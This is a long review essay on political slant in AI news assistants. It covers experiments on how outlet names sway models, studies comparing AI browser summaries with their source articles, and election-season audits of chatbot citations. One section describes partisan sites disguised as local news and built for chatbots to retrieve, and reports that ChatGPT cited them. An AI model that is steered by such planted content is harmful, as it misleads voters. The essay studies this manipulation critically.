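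Other kinds of labels have little effect on some models. *Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) had GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rate the logic of news comments labeled as the work of people, AI or both. The models' ratings stayed largely stable, while human participants judged fallacies more leniently when the label credited a person. By contrast, the earlier *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025) found that four models agreed closely about anonymous statements, but much less when told what type of author wrote each one, such as a person of a given nationality.

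One possible explanation is that labels matter most when the text doesn't show which item is better. A model can find a fallacy in the comment itself, but it may have little reason to prefer one of two competent reports of the same strike, a choice news curators face constantly.

### Asking a model to be fair

Telling the model not to be biased had little effect in Khan and colleagues' AllSides test, and sometimes increased the preference for left-leaning and centrist outlets. Dai and colleagues tried a request for unbiased citations and a longer prompt that had the model analyze each article's political bias first. Both increased the left tilt in nearly all cases. Perhaps such prompts increase a model's preference for outlets it rates as unbiased, but neither experiment tested this.

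Song and colleagues gave five models facts about the sources. Telling the models that a shop's web address had no relation to its prices changed their choices by at most 1.3 points. Selections of the preferred shop fell by 7 to 23 points when the researchers told the models that the disfavored shop was usually cheap. This second statement offsets the bias more than it removes it, and the developer has to know in advance which source the model disfavors.

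The prompts in Pagan and colleagues' experiment had much larger effects because they changed the model's selection criteria. Asking for popular posts almost eliminated the left tilt, although no developer would choose that aim for a news briefing just to reduce the tilt. A developer could instead write several prompts for a sensible aim, measure the slant each produces on the same pools, and keep the one that produces the least.

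Hiding outlets' names works better than instructing a model to be fair, but as Dai and colleagues point out, it also removes a useful sign of credibility. A curator that cannot distinguish Reuters from a site launched last week may pass on more falsehoods.

### Why a name might matter

Models may prefer certain outlets because they have learned which brands have a good reputation, not because of the outlets' politics. Khan and colleagues tested this crudely by counting documents in ten training collections that contained both an outlet's name and the phrase "journalistic standards." The counts did not explain the rankings, since Fox News had many such documents and ranked low, while CNN and the BBC had few and ranked high. This is weak evidence against the reputation explanation, because the counts include both praise and criticism.

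Reputation can't fully explain why outlets' names affect models' judgments, because invented names also have an effect. Park and Kim (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Media Outlet Name Bias in Large Language Models*, asked models to label articles as left, center or right and varied the outlet's name. Fictitious right-wing names moved Qwen2.5-72B's labels about 0.4 to the right on a scale from −1 to 1. This is a good reason to mask outlets' names when a model scores articles, as Braghieri and colleagues did.

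The most serious rival explanation for apparent slant is that models favor sources that seem reliable. Schuster and colleagues used invented sources with no political leaning, and the models still favored governments over newspapers and newspapers over individuals. They also favored newspapers with larger circulations. Repeating a claim from a less favored source could reverse these preferences, which is a concern for news pools that contain many copies of the same wire story.

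Song and colleagues showed how such a preference can arise in training without anyone intending it. They trained three small models to choose the better of two products, with made-up shop names attached. When one shop's name appeared on the better product in 80% of the training pairs, the models later chose that shop's product 70% to 75% of the time when both products were equally good. A model that learned from mostly accurate articles in one group of newspapers could similarly come to favor those newspapers by name.

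Reliability and political leaning are hard to separate in the news experiments. Khan and colleagues' left-leaning outlets include the Associated Press, NPR and Bloomberg, and their right-leaning ones include Breitbart, Newsmax and the Epoch Times. A model that selected only for careful reporting might favor the left-leaning group, and under a reliability-first baseline some of that preference would not count as slant. A better test would use invented outlets and vary their stated accuracy records and stated leanings independently.

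Writing style could also affect which articles models choose. The small left tilt that remained after Dai and colleagues removed the outlets' names might come from the articles' arguments, quality or prose. It might also come from the outlets themselves, because an article's text can reveal its publisher. Chun, Choi and Kwon (2025), in *Political Bias Prediction Models Focus on Source Cues, Not Semantics*, found that models trained only to predict an article's political bias tended to predict its source as well. However, style cannot explain the effect of swapping names, since the text stays the same.

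Position in the prompt cannot explain the models' preference for certain outlets. Khan et al., Dai et al. and Schuster et al. all varied the order of the items, so a habit of choosing the first one would favor no outlet on average. In real use, though, an agent usually sees the items in only one order. If its search tool puts certain outlets at the top, position and source preference could reinforce each other.

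Errors in the leaning labels would mostly make a tilt look smaller. If a random 10% of Dai and colleagues' pairs had their labels reversed, a true CPI of 10% would be measured as 8%. Systematic errors are worse because they can shift the measured tilt in one direction. For example, AllSides moved the Associated Press out of its center category in 2022, which makes a model that favors wire services look more left-leaning. Ruiz Iglesias, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026), in *Stop using Media Bias/Fact Check in research*, object that another popular set of ratings amounts to one person's opinions. But mislabeling affects only how we describe a source preference. If swapping two outlets' names changes a model's choice, the names influenced that choice, whatever the outlets' politics.

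### Beyond the fixed pool

Experiments that give models a fixed pool of items don't measure how items reach that pool. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports that Grok 4 cited the BBC in 28.5% of its answers and GPT-5 in 0.2%. The likely reasons include the BBC's restrictions on automated collection of its articles and how far each company complies with them. GPT-5 might choose BBC articles as often as Grok 4 when it has access to them, but seldom have that access. An experiment that gives both models the same BBC article would miss any difference in access.

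The news experiments also have models make each choice with no memory of the reader. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) added memory in the form of a short stored note about the user, which varied across trials. In 3,000 trials, six models answered questions about the 2026 US midterm elections from fixed search results. A note that the user preferred a certain publisher made that publisher 33 to 39 percentage points more likely to appear among the first three sources cited. This is personalization, since the user had expressed the preference.

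Other notes had effects that the user might not want. A note that the user was a Republican, or distrusted mainstream media, moved citations to the right. The note about distrust also increased citations of sources with misinformation or conspiracy theories by 6.3 points, even though distrusting mainstream media is not a request for such sources. This effect differed greatly between models.

Hagar supplied these notes, so the experiment shows what a memory does once it exists, not how often agents would write one like it.

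## Comparing articles with their AI summaries

To measure how an agent's summaries change the stories it selects, researchers score each article and its summary on the same scales and compare the scores. The article is the baseline, so a left-wing summary of an equally left-wing article counts as no change. This separates the agent's framing from its choice of articles.

Xia, Batorski and colleagues (2026) made the largest such comparison in *AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias*. They sampled 1,000 political articles from each of 15 US outlets (five left-leaning, five centrist and five right-leaning), published between January 2024 and June 2025. In February and March 2026, a script opened each article in Google Chrome, Microsoft Edge and Perplexity's Comet and requested the browser's standard summary. Each request began a new conversation,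 so memory did not affect the summaries. All three browsers summarized 13,777 of the articles, producing 41,331 summaries.

OpenAI's GPT-5.2 then rated every article and summary for ideology, from −2 (very left) to 2 (very right), for stance toward each party (negative, neutral or positive), and for levels of anger and fear. Ideology and stance can differ, since an article may attack a Republican senator's ethics without taking a left-wing view of any policy. To measure accuracy, GPT-5.5 split each summary into sentences and checked each one against the article.

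### Fairly accurate and calmer on average

The articles supported 82.8% of the sentences in an average summary and contradicted 2.5%. The other 14.7% contained something that the article neither confirmed nor ruled out. Edge's summaries had the highest share of supported sentences (88.3%), followed by Comet's (83.4%) and Chrome's (76.6%). Accuracy did not differ significantly between left-leaning and right-leaning outlets.

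Most of the errors were small, such as crediting two people jointly with remarks that each had made separately. Xia and colleagues estimate that fewer than 1% of sentences contained an invented claim. But those sentences were spread out, and 9 of the 90 summaries the researchers read closely had one. At that rate, someone who reads ten summaries a day would come across an invented claim about once a day.

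On average, the summaries were less partisan than the articles, although most slanted articles did not get a milder summary. A less biased summary was produced for 28.3% of left-leaning articles and 33.3% of right-leaning ones, while 94.7% of neutral articles got a neutral summary. The summaries reduced anger in 56.1% of the articles that expressed it and introduced it in 2.3% of the others. They reduced fear less often (21.2%) and introduced it more often (11.7%), usually because they kept a threat but dropped the hedges around it. For example, one article began by saying that a fire was under control and then described how it started. Its summaries put the outbreak first and scored higher for fear.

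The rates behind these averages varied by topic. On immigration, the browsers toned down 36% of right-leaning articles and 16% of left-leaning ones. On Israel and the Middle East, they toned down 33% of right-leaning articles and 45% of left-leaning ones.

### How a month's reading can tilt

The browsers treated the two parties less evenly. The table gives the share of partisan articles that received a more neutral summary.

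| Article's stance | Edge | Chrome | Comet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favorable to Republicans (835 articles) | 53% | 40% | 31% | 41.2% |
| Critical of Republicans (4,203) | 24% | 24% | 20% | 22.6% |
| Favorable to Democrats (752) | 37% | 38% | 30% | 34.9% |
| Critical of Democrats (2,136) | 37% | 33% | 30% | 33.3% |

Suppose someone uses Edge to summarize 200 articles in a month, 100 favorable to Republicans and 100 critical of them. At Edge's rates, 47 summaries would still be favorable and 76 would still be critical. The articles were balanced, but the summaries would include 29 more critical than favorable, even though no summary was more partisan than its article. A test that scored each summary for neutrality would count every change as an improvement.

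The result depends on what the person reads. Edge neutralizes more favorable articles than critical ones only if:

0.53 × favorable articles > 0.24 × critical articles

Summarizing widens the gap between the numbers of critical and favorable items when there are fewer than about 2.2 critical articles for each favorable one. Xia and colleagues' sample had five, so the gap shrank, from 3,368 among the articles to 2,901 among Edge's summaries, counting the few neutral articles that gained a stance. But the ratio of critical to favorable items rose from 5.0 to 7.2. An audit should report both measures, because Edge's summaries were kinder to Republicans by the gap and harsher by the ratio.

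The ideology scores give a clearer result. The sample had 442 more left-leaning articles than right-leaning ones. The difference was 890 among Edge's summaries, 197 among Comet's and 161 among Chrome's. Edge therefore doubled the sample's lean to the left, and the other two browsers more than halved it. Even Edge's shift was small, from 3.2% of all items to 6.5%.

### The articles or the browser?

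Xia and colleagues reply that the asymmetry may come from the articles. They read 20 articles alongside the summaries and noticed that praise often took the form of upbeat framing or one-sided quotation, which is easily lost in a summary. Criticism was more often the substance of the article. They also found that articles critical of Republicans tended to focus solely on that criticism, while criticism of Democrats was often a side theme in an article that praised Republicans. In the full sample, 27% of articles critical of Democrats were also favorable to Republicans, while 14% of those critical of Republicans were favorable to Democrats.

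This could plausibly explain the average. But if praise were easier to lose, praise of Democrats should also have been lost at a higher rate than criticism of them, and the two rates were nearly equal. It also can't easily explain the differences between browsers, since all three summarized the same articles. Edge and Chrome were within four points of each other on three of the four kinds of article, but 13 points apart on articles favorable to Republicans.

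Xia and colleagues accept that Edge may be biased here. Edge usually introduces its text as a "clear, concise summary," but it replaced "concise" with "neutral" for 6.6% of articles favorable to Republicans and 1.9% of those favorable to Democrats.

The study may also miss some uneven treatment because it excludes two right-wing sites, Breitbart and ZeroHedge, whose pages the browsers consistently declined to summarize. When a browser declines to summarize an article, a reader who relies on summaries sees none of its content.

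A name-swap experiment could test the reply. Zhou and Tan (2023), in *Entity-Based Evaluation of Political Bias in Automatic Summarization*, swapped the names of Donald Trump and Joe Biden in news articles and found consistent differences between the resulting summaries. Trump and Biden have well-known records, so some of the altered articles may have conflicted with what the models had learned about them. To avoid this, researchers could write articles praising or criticizing invented state legislators, make a Republican and a Democratic version of each, and open both in Edge from the same plain website. If the asymmetry comes from how journalists write, it should disappear. Detecting a gap as large as Edge's 53% versus 37% would take about 150 articles of praise in each version.

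### When one model grades another

Nearly all of these figures depend on GPT-5.2's judgment. Comparing articles with summaries cancels any error that affects every text equally, but not errors that differ between parties or between long and short texts. *From Entity Mentions to Tone* (2026) cites an experiment in which language models rated the tone of otherwise identical phrases differently depending on which politician they named.

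Models also overuse the middle category. *Left, Right, or Center?* (Kennedy, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 12,000 articles, split evenly among the three categories. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, matched the reference labels 48% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. All the commercial models favored the "center" label. If a grader overuses "center" more on short, plain summaries than on long articles, its labels will show neutralization that didn't happen.

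Kennedy and colleagues also asked models for deliberately slanted summaries and had Gemini 3 Pro grade them. Gemini labeled 88.8% of GPT-5's left-wing summaries as left, but only 60.5% of its right-wing ones as right. Because Gemini was the only grader, it is unclear whether GPT-5 wrote weaker right-wing summaries or Gemini was worse at recognizing them.

Researchers usually check a model's ratings by having people score a sample. In Xia and colleagues' study, two annotators rated 25 articles and their 75 summaries. GPT-5.2's ratings matched one annotator's 80% of the time for ideology, 92% for stance toward Democrats and 82% for stance toward Republicans. The two annotators matched each other 79%, 93% and 86% of the time, so the model agreed with that annotator about as often as a second person did.

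Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, found the same on a larger scale. The three, all PhD students, coded texts from 14 political science studies alongside 13 models. Recent models agreed with the students about as often as the students agreed with each other, and models disagreed most on the texts that also divided people. But those were yes-or-no tasks, which are simpler than rating texts on a left-right scale. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) used such a scale for 100 chatbot replies. The average score from three model judges correlated with human ratings at 0.626, which means it accounted for about 39% of the variation in those ratings.

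Good overall agreement can hide large errors within a category. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) tested three small open models on tweets. One correctly estimated that 43% of a sample was hate speech, but it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and wrongly flagged 24% of the harmless ones. All three models also labeled many tweets opposing abortion as neutral.

For the partisan asymmetry, 25 articles are far too few. Only 6% of the full sample was favorable to Republicans, so a random 25 would include one or two such articles. False labels also do more damage in a small category. Suppose a browser neutralizes exactly 20% of partisan articles, whichever side they favor. Now suppose the grader mislabels 175 neutral articles as favorable to Republicans and another 175 as critical of them (about 2% of neutral articles each way), then correctly labels their summaries neutral. The apparent neutralization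 rates are:

favorable: (175 + 0.20 × 660) / 835 ≈ 37%

critical: (175 + 0.20 × 4,028) / 4,203 ≈ 23%

An unbiased browser would then produce most of the reported gap between 41.2% and 22.6%. Nobody knows whether GPT-5.2 made this many errors of this kind, but an agreement rate of 82% is low enough to allow it. Such errors would not explain why Edge differs from Chrome, because both comparisons use the same article labels.

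Researchers could reduce the problem by using one grader to find the partisan articles and an unrelated one to score the change. They could also have people code 200 of the 835 articles favorable to Republicans and 200 critical ones, along with their summaries. This would take a few weeks, and researchers would learn more about the asymmetry from it than from another 10,000 machine-graded summaries.

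### What the summary leaves out

Omissions need a separate measure because accuracy scores cover only the sentences in the summary. A summary of the port strike could leave out every fact that helps the union and still score 100% for accuracy. *OmitEHR* (2026), a study of hospital records, splits the problem into two judgments: whether a source sentence belongs in a summary, and whether the summary covers it.

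News editors could mark the important facts in an article, and the side each one favors, without seeing the summary. Suppose that in an article about a dock strike they mark six facts that favor the dockworkers and six that favor the port, and the summary includes two of the dockworkers' facts and four of the port's. The omission rates are 67% and 33%. One such summary is weak evidence of slant, but if the gap averaged 33 points over hundreds of articles on the strike, the summarizer would be strongly slanted.

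Karkehabadi, Hassanpour and Banchs (2026), in *COVERAGE-TRACE*, tried to automate the second judgment. They change one fact in the source and calculate how much less probable a language model then finds the same summary, averaged over its tokens (words or parts of words):

Δ = log P(summary | original source) − log P(summary | altered source)

A summary that mentions an 8% pay cut becomes less probable when the figure in the article is changed to 3%, while the probability of a summary that never mentions pay should barely change.

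On 80 pairs of summaries of meeting transcripts, the method ranked a summary with an omission above one without it 76% to 83% of the time, depending on the model. Chance is 50%, and the best rival method scored 64%. But rewording a fact without changing its meaning also alters the probabilities. After an adjustment for this, a simpler version of the method that changes each fact only once scored 59% to 62%. These scores are too low for judging individual news summaries, so for now human coders will have to check a large share of them.

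### Studies that found more framing

Not every study has found AI summaries more neutral. *P3Sum* (Liu, Feng and colleagues) reported that earlier summarizers altered an article's political stance in more than half of cases. *Frame In, Frame Out* (Pastorino and Moosavi, 2025) found that many larger models, including older versions of GPT-4 and Claude, framed BBC stories more often than human summarizers did. In political news, about 53% of the human-written summaries were framed, and nearly all the stronger models exceeded that rate.

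A jury of three OpenAI models did the labeling, and Pastorino and Moosavi used 320 expert labels to correct it. Experts agreed with 77.8% of the jury's "framed" labels and found framing in 16.3% of the summaries that the jury had passed. If the jury labels 60% of a system's summaries as framed, the corrected rate is:

0.60 × 0.778 + 0.40 × 0.163 ≈ 53%

Other auditors could easily copy this correction, but it assumes that the jury makes the same errors on every system's writing. The experts labeled only model-written summaries, so if the jury is more lenient with human prose, the comparison with people is inaccurate.

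The result is compatible with Xia and colleagues' because the baselines differ. A summary can be calmer than the original article and still contain more interpretation than the single sentence a BBC journalist would write. "Framed" also doesn't imply a political direction here, so a model could frame more stories without favoring either party.

In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, Huang, Maab and Yamagishi (2026) had 13 open models combine several articles about the same event into one summary, which is closer to what a news agent does. The models underrepresented centrist perspectives and overrepresented partisan ones. Instructions to be fair had mixed effects, and in all three model families the summaries then included a smaller share of the people, places and organizations named in the articles. A developer who checked only the tone of the summaries could miss that loss.

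An older classifier labeled the politics of the summaries, and it may treat a sentence that reports a partisan's argument as partisan. If so, a summary that fairly presented both sides would look less centrist than one that left both out. Merging articles may also in fact produce more partisan summaries than condensing them one at a time. To find out, researchers could have the same model summarize the same articles separately and together, then have people score the summaries without knowing which are which.

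## Audits of news assistants in use

To test a whole news assistant, including its search tool, researchers have to ask it for news as a reader would and record its replies. They repeat the questions for days or weeks because both the news and the replies vary.

### How a repeated-query audit works

The researchers first settle on the exact wording of their questions and keep it the same, so that a change in the results can't come from new wording. A script sends the questions at set times and saves each answer with the links it cites. Some systems also show the searches they ran and the pages they found, and the script saves those too. The researchers then look up each cited outlet's political leaning or reliability in published ratings. They also put the same questions to a comparison system, such as Google News, which helps separate the assistant's slant from the slant of that week's news.

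A team at MIT audited 12 models during the 2024 US presidential campaign. It put more than 12,000 prompts to them almost daily from July to November and collected over 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The team's paper, *Large-Scale, Longitudinal Study of Large Language Models During the 2024 US Election* (2025), points to years of social media research in which even minor differences in curation affected public opinion.

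MIT researchers built the LLM Election Observatory for the 2026 midterms. MIT News' *What AI chatbots are saying about the midterms* describes how it tracks both popular chatbots' answers and where they get their information. The project's leaders told the New York Times that it was too early for firm conclusions about bias or accuracy because they were still working out how to analyze the data rigorously (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User*).

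### Three chatbots against Google News

Minici and colleagues audited GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 8 p.m. every day from May 15 to May 21, 2025. They asked each model for the ten latest online news articles on 24 topics, including the Gaza war and US tariffs, and searched Google News for the same topics. That made 168 requests to each system.

| System | Links returned | Different sites | Sites per topic | Gini index |
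|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google News | 1,677 | 291 | 19.8 | 0.61 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 860 | 117 | 15.2 | 0.65 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1,252 | 157 | 13.1 | 0.61 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 1,657 | 127 | 11.1 | 0.78 |

The Gini index measures how unevenly a system spreads its links among the sites it uses:

G = Σ_i Σ_j |x_i − x_j| / (2n²·x̄)

Here x_i is the number of links to site i, n is the number of sites, and x̄ is the average number of links per site. The Gini index is 0 if every site gets the same number of links and close to 1 if one site gets nearly all of them. Claude used about half as many sites as Google News but spread its links among them just as evenly. GPT-4o Mini returned nearly as many links as Google News but concentrated them on a few sites. It was the only model with a significantly higher index than Google News in topic-by-topic comparisons.

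The researchers measured outlets' political slant with ratings from the website Media Bias/Fact Check, which run from −3 (extreme left) to 3 (extreme right). GPT-4o Mini and Claude cited outlets to the right of those on Google News, and Gemini cited outlets slightly to the left. All the differences were small, roughly 0.2 points or less.

A model's average can shift to the right on this measure even if the model does not favor right-wing sites. Google News showed the New York Times and the Guardian more than the models did, and raters usually place both left of center. Showing them less often moves the average to the right even if wire services take their place. Claude also linked more often to official and campaigning organizations, including the White House, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention and the American Civil Liberties Union, which fit poorly on a scale designed for news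 outlets.

Whether Claude's sources were more or less reliable than Google News's depended on the ratings used. They were slightly less reliable according to Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting, but all three models' sources were more reliable than Google News's according to a list that Wikipedia's editors maintain. The two lists cover different sites, so both results could be correct, but an audit that used only one list would have reported only one of them.

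Minici and colleagues also repeated the audit with a one-line description of the reader in the prompt, covering every combination of young or old, male or female, rich or poor, and left-wing or right-wing. None of the 16 descriptions significantly changed the results. A chatbot might store much more than this about a regular user, but the researchers did not test memory.

### Citations from real users' questions

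*News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (Yang, 2025) uses 24,069 conversations from AI Search Arena, a site where people put a question to two AI search systems and pick the better answer. This avoids relying on questions written by auditors, which may differ from the ones people ask. The conversations date from March to May 2025 and cover 12 models from OpenAI, Google and Perplexity. The answers contained about 366,000 citations, of which 9% went to news outlets.

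Yang scored the outlets by audience, based on what more than 1.5 million American Twitter users with known voter registrations had shared. The table shows proportions of each company's news citations.

| Company | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Top 20 outlets | Gini index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 14.5% | 0.3% | 67.3% | 0.83 |
| Google | 26.3% | 0.8% | 31.9% | 0.69 |
| Perplexity | 23.6% | 1.2% | 28.5% | 0.77 |

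Right-leaning outlets were almost absent from all three companies' answers. The left-leaning figures are harder to interpret, because each outlet's score depends on which Americans shared it on Twitter. El País, Le Monde, the Russian business site RBC and the website Know Your Meme all count as left-leaning, and together they made up nearly a third of OpenAI's left-leaning citations. Many of the questions were about technology, sport or entertainment, so a left-leaning citation may not be political.

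How the companies compare can also depend on a single outlet's label. The Associated Press (AP) received 12.2% of OpenAI's news citations. Yang's data labels it centrist, but AllSides no longer does. If Yang had counted AP as left-leaning, OpenAI's left-leaning share would have been 26.7% and Google's 28.3%, and most of the gap between them would have disappeared.

Rarely cited outlets can raise a curator's Gini index, as they did for Perplexity. Its top 20 outlets got a smaller share of its citations than Google's top 20 got of Google's, yet its index was higher. Perplexity cited 1,430 news outlets, many of them only once or twice, while Google cited 881. Suppose a curator cites ten outlets ten times each, for a Gini index of 0. If it then cites ten more outlets once each, the index rises to 0.41, although its readers now see more variety. Auditors should report the top outlets' share and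 the number of outlets alongside the index.

In 1,534 comparisons where both answers cited news, neither the political leaning nor the quality of the cited outlets significantly affected which answer people preferred. They tended to prefer longer answers. If a company tuned its model on such votes, it would get little signal to correct a slant in its sources.

### Following the search

The audits by Minici and Yang record what an assistant cites but not how it found and chose those sources. Miyazaki and Thompson (2026), in *Inside AI's election news diet*, separately tracked what each model searched for, which pages it found and which it cited. Every day from October 17 to November 3, 2026, they asked five models the same open-ended question about each of the 35 US Senate races. They recorded more than 15,750 answers, or about five per model, race and day.

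The models already differed in what they searched for. Claude searched for polls in 30% of its answers and for the candidates' positions in only 6%. GPT and Gemini hardly ever searched for polls and instead looked up the candidates' positions. Grok searched for nearly everything, including how to vote. None of these search patterns obviously favors a party, but they affect what a voter learns. A voter who asked Claude would be more likely to hear who was ahead, and less likely to hear what the candidates wanted to do, than one who asked GPT.

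The citations differed just as much. About a quarter of GPT's went to government websites, mostly those of state election offices, and almost a fifth went to the candidates' own campaign sites. More than half of Claude's went to news outlets, and almost none went to government or campaign sites. Among news outlets, GPT relied most on AP, Claude on Yahoo, Gemini on PBS and Grok on the New York Times. Some models cited Kalshi, a market where people bet on events, more often than any site that averages polls.

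An auditor using outlet scores would have to drop around 40% of GPT's citations, because ratings of news outlets don't cover campaign sites or election offices. The campaign sites are probably the most partisan pages in the log. The auditor could simply count them by party. If GPT cited the Democrat's site in 30 races and the Republican's in 20, that would be worth knowing whatever the outlet scores showed. The auditor would also have to check whether both candidates in each race had comparably detailed sites.

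When asked the same question on the same day, most pairs of models had less than 10% of their sources in common. This makes it risky to talk about the slant of "AI" in general, since two people with different assistants read almost entirely different sources. But some of the difference may be chance. If two GPT answers from the same day shared only 30% of their sources, a 10% overlap between GPT and Claude would be less striking than if the two GPT answers shared 90%. The five daily answers are enough to calculate how much each model overlaps with itself, and I would want to see that figure before attributing all of the difference to the companies.

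### A broadcaster that never appeared

A citation log can also show who is not cited. *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services* (Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues, 2026) tested a question-answering service that ran on Google's Gemini models before Iceland's referendum of August 29, 2026, on whether to resume talks about joining the European Union. The researchers generated 287 questions covering the public debate. The system answered each question twice, once by searching the web and once from an archive of articles that experts wrote between 2011 and 2013.

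In its 287 web-search answers, the system never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster and the country's most widely used news source. If it cited RÚV in 1% of such answers, there would be only about a 1 in 18 chance of seeing no citations in 287. Experts reviewed 187 of the web-search answers and flagged at least one source in 35% of them, nearly always as untrustworthy or irrelevant. They flagged sources from the archive far less often, and only for being out of date, but the archive often had nothing on the question.

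The log does not show why RÚV was absent. The search tool may have failed to reach its pages or ranked them too low, or the model may have chosen not to use them. The absence is not a political slant by itself, but it would be one if the sources used in RÚV's place favored one side of the referendum.

The system already had instructions to prefer a list of trusted sites. In a separate test, adding that list raised the listed sites' share of citations from 12% to 21%. As in the experiments on source preference, asking a model to choose differently had a limited effect.

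### Partisan sites that look like local news

Outsiders can also create slant by publishing pages for assistants to find. In September 2026, the ratings company NewsGuard published a test in Politico that measured how often chatbots cite partisan sites that look like local newspapers. It chose six left-leaning and six right-leaning sites and gave seven chatbots election prompts related to those sites. According to Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026), 48.2% of the 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan.

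ChatGPT had the highest rate (70.8%) and Grok the lowest (29.2%). If the total was evenly divided, each chatbot gave only 24 answers, so a rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 20 points. The gap between ChatGPT and Grok is probably real, but the order of the five chatbots between them could easily change in a second test.

Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period. More left-leaning pages may therefore have been available, in which case the gap is not evidence that the chatbots favor left-leaning sites. NewsGuard also built its prompts around these sites, so the combined 48.2% does not estimate how often ordinary voters see them. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the result because it sells a browser extension that shows its ratings inside ChatGPT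 and Gemini.

NPR found a network of sites that was even more clearly made for chatbots. *Websites pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026) reported that ChatGPT picked up these sites, which were of unknown origin and targeted key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Cited Sites Posing as Local News That Promote Democratic House Candidates* (2026) reports that NPR put 37 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google search on October 22 and 23. ChatGPT cited the network in 19 of its answers. Gemini never cited it, though it declined to answer seven times.

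One of the sites, the Kalamazoo Beacon, had published 16 stories, all about the same Democratic candidate. When NPR asked which candidates in his district cared about affordability, ChatGPT listed him first, credited him with the most detailed published plan, and linked to the Beacon. The network was about five weeks old. Its sites allowed AI companies' crawlers, presented many articles as questions and answers, and listed their articles in a plain-text file meant for language models.

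NPR asked each question only once, a weakness because a second try might have produced different sources. When it later ran one query five times, the choice of source was more stable than the wording. ChatGPT cited the Beacon every time, but only some of the answers described the candidate's plan as the most detailed.

Gemini did not cite the network in this audit, but it might have done so three weeks earlier. In early October, at least one of the network's sites appeared on the first page of Google's search results, above the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia. Google said that its AI features rely on its search rankings, and that it had detected a policy violation and acted on it.

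A comparison with the candidate pool could miss this kind of slant because the sites are already in the pool. An auditor could also record how old each cited site is and whether it covers more than one political candidate.

### The same account with memory on and off

Most audits use a developer interface or a fresh account, neither of which has a regular user's history. For *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers at Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy therefore ran their test inside people's own accounts. In the last days before the midterms, 160 ChatGPT users in five states with competitive Senate races installed a browser extension that sent each question four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off.

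The two answers without memory show how much the slant varies by chance, and the researchers subtracted that from the difference that memory made:

effect of memory = average |on − off| − average |off₁ − off₂|

Two AI judges, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, scored every answer from −3 (favors the Democrats) to 3 (favors the Republicans) without knowing whether memory was on. Memory's effect was 0.12 standard deviations, or about 0.1 points on the seven-point scale. That figure doesn't show which party the answers moved toward, and it could be positive just because memory made the answers more variable. But the researchers also found that memory moved answers an average of 0.10 standard deviations toward the user's own party, equivalent to moving one answer in twelve by a full point.

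The effect is small, and CITP describes its results as preliminary. They cover only one product and people who were willing to install the extension. The test also measures only the effect of memory, not all personalization, because a model may still receive the user's name and approximate location when memory is off.

An ordinary audit would probably miss this effect for two reasons. First, if memory moves Democrats' answers left and Republicans' answers right by the same amount, the average over all users doesn't change. Second, the researchers found no substantial difference in sources or tone, so the slant seems to come from what the answers emphasize. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (Tameez, 2026), a Nieman Lab article, quotes an earlier version of the results, in which answers had slightly fewer citations of government websites and were 3% shorter. Neither change would look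 like political slant in a citation log.

Hagar's experiment, by contrast, found that a stored note identifying the user as a Republican moved citations to the right. The two results are compatible, since Hagar's notes stated the user's politics outright, while real memories may contain only hints, such as a job or a hometown. CITP's test also let ChatGPT run its own searches, whereas Hagar's models chose from fixed results.

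### Why the audits disagree

The audits do not agree on which way AI assistants lean, partly because they compare them with different things.

| Audit | Questions | Baseline | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minici and colleagues, May 2025 | 24 fixed topics | Google News | GPT and Claude right, Gemini slightly left |
| Yang, March–May 2025 | Real users' questions | Even split | Left for all three companies |
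| NewsGuard, September 2026 | Prompts about 12 partisan sites | Equal number of sites per side | Left |
| CITP, October–November 2026 | Election questions in users' accounts | Same account without memory | Toward the user's party |

The first two audits, which took place at about the same time, could both be right even though they seem to contradict each other. Earlier audits that Yang reviews found that Google's results lean left, so an assistant can be right of Google News and still left of an even split. One of those earlier audits, with more than 80,000 queries in 11 countries, found this for a search tool built on GPT-4o. The two 2025 audits also rank the companies they share in the same order. In both, OpenAI's models cited sources that leaned less to the left than those cited by Google's models.

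The wording of an audit question can matter more than which company's assistant is tested. A design studio called Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in nearly 500 midterm races and told them to name one candidate. Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time and GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026). Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers and the site of Turning Point Action, a conservative group, in 23%. Yet when Miyazaki and Thompson asked Grok an open-ended question that same month, it relied on the New York Times more than any other news outlet. An auditor who asked only the first question would get a very different idea of Grok's sources from one who asked only the second.

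The interface is another likely cause. OpenAI objected that Convovo's test used a developer interface and did not reflect what people see in ChatGPT. The objection is partly valid because the app adds its own instructions, search tools and memory, but it applies equally to audits with results more favorable to OpenAI.

The audits' different dates and countries also make them harder to compare. The models from the 2025 audits are now old, the 2026 audits took place during an American election campaign, and the Icelandic test concerned a question that doesn't divide neatly into left and right. Someone could test how much the labels and baselines matter by scoring Minici and colleagues' links with Yang's audience ratings, and Yang's citations with Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings. This would require no new queries, and Yang's conversations are already public.

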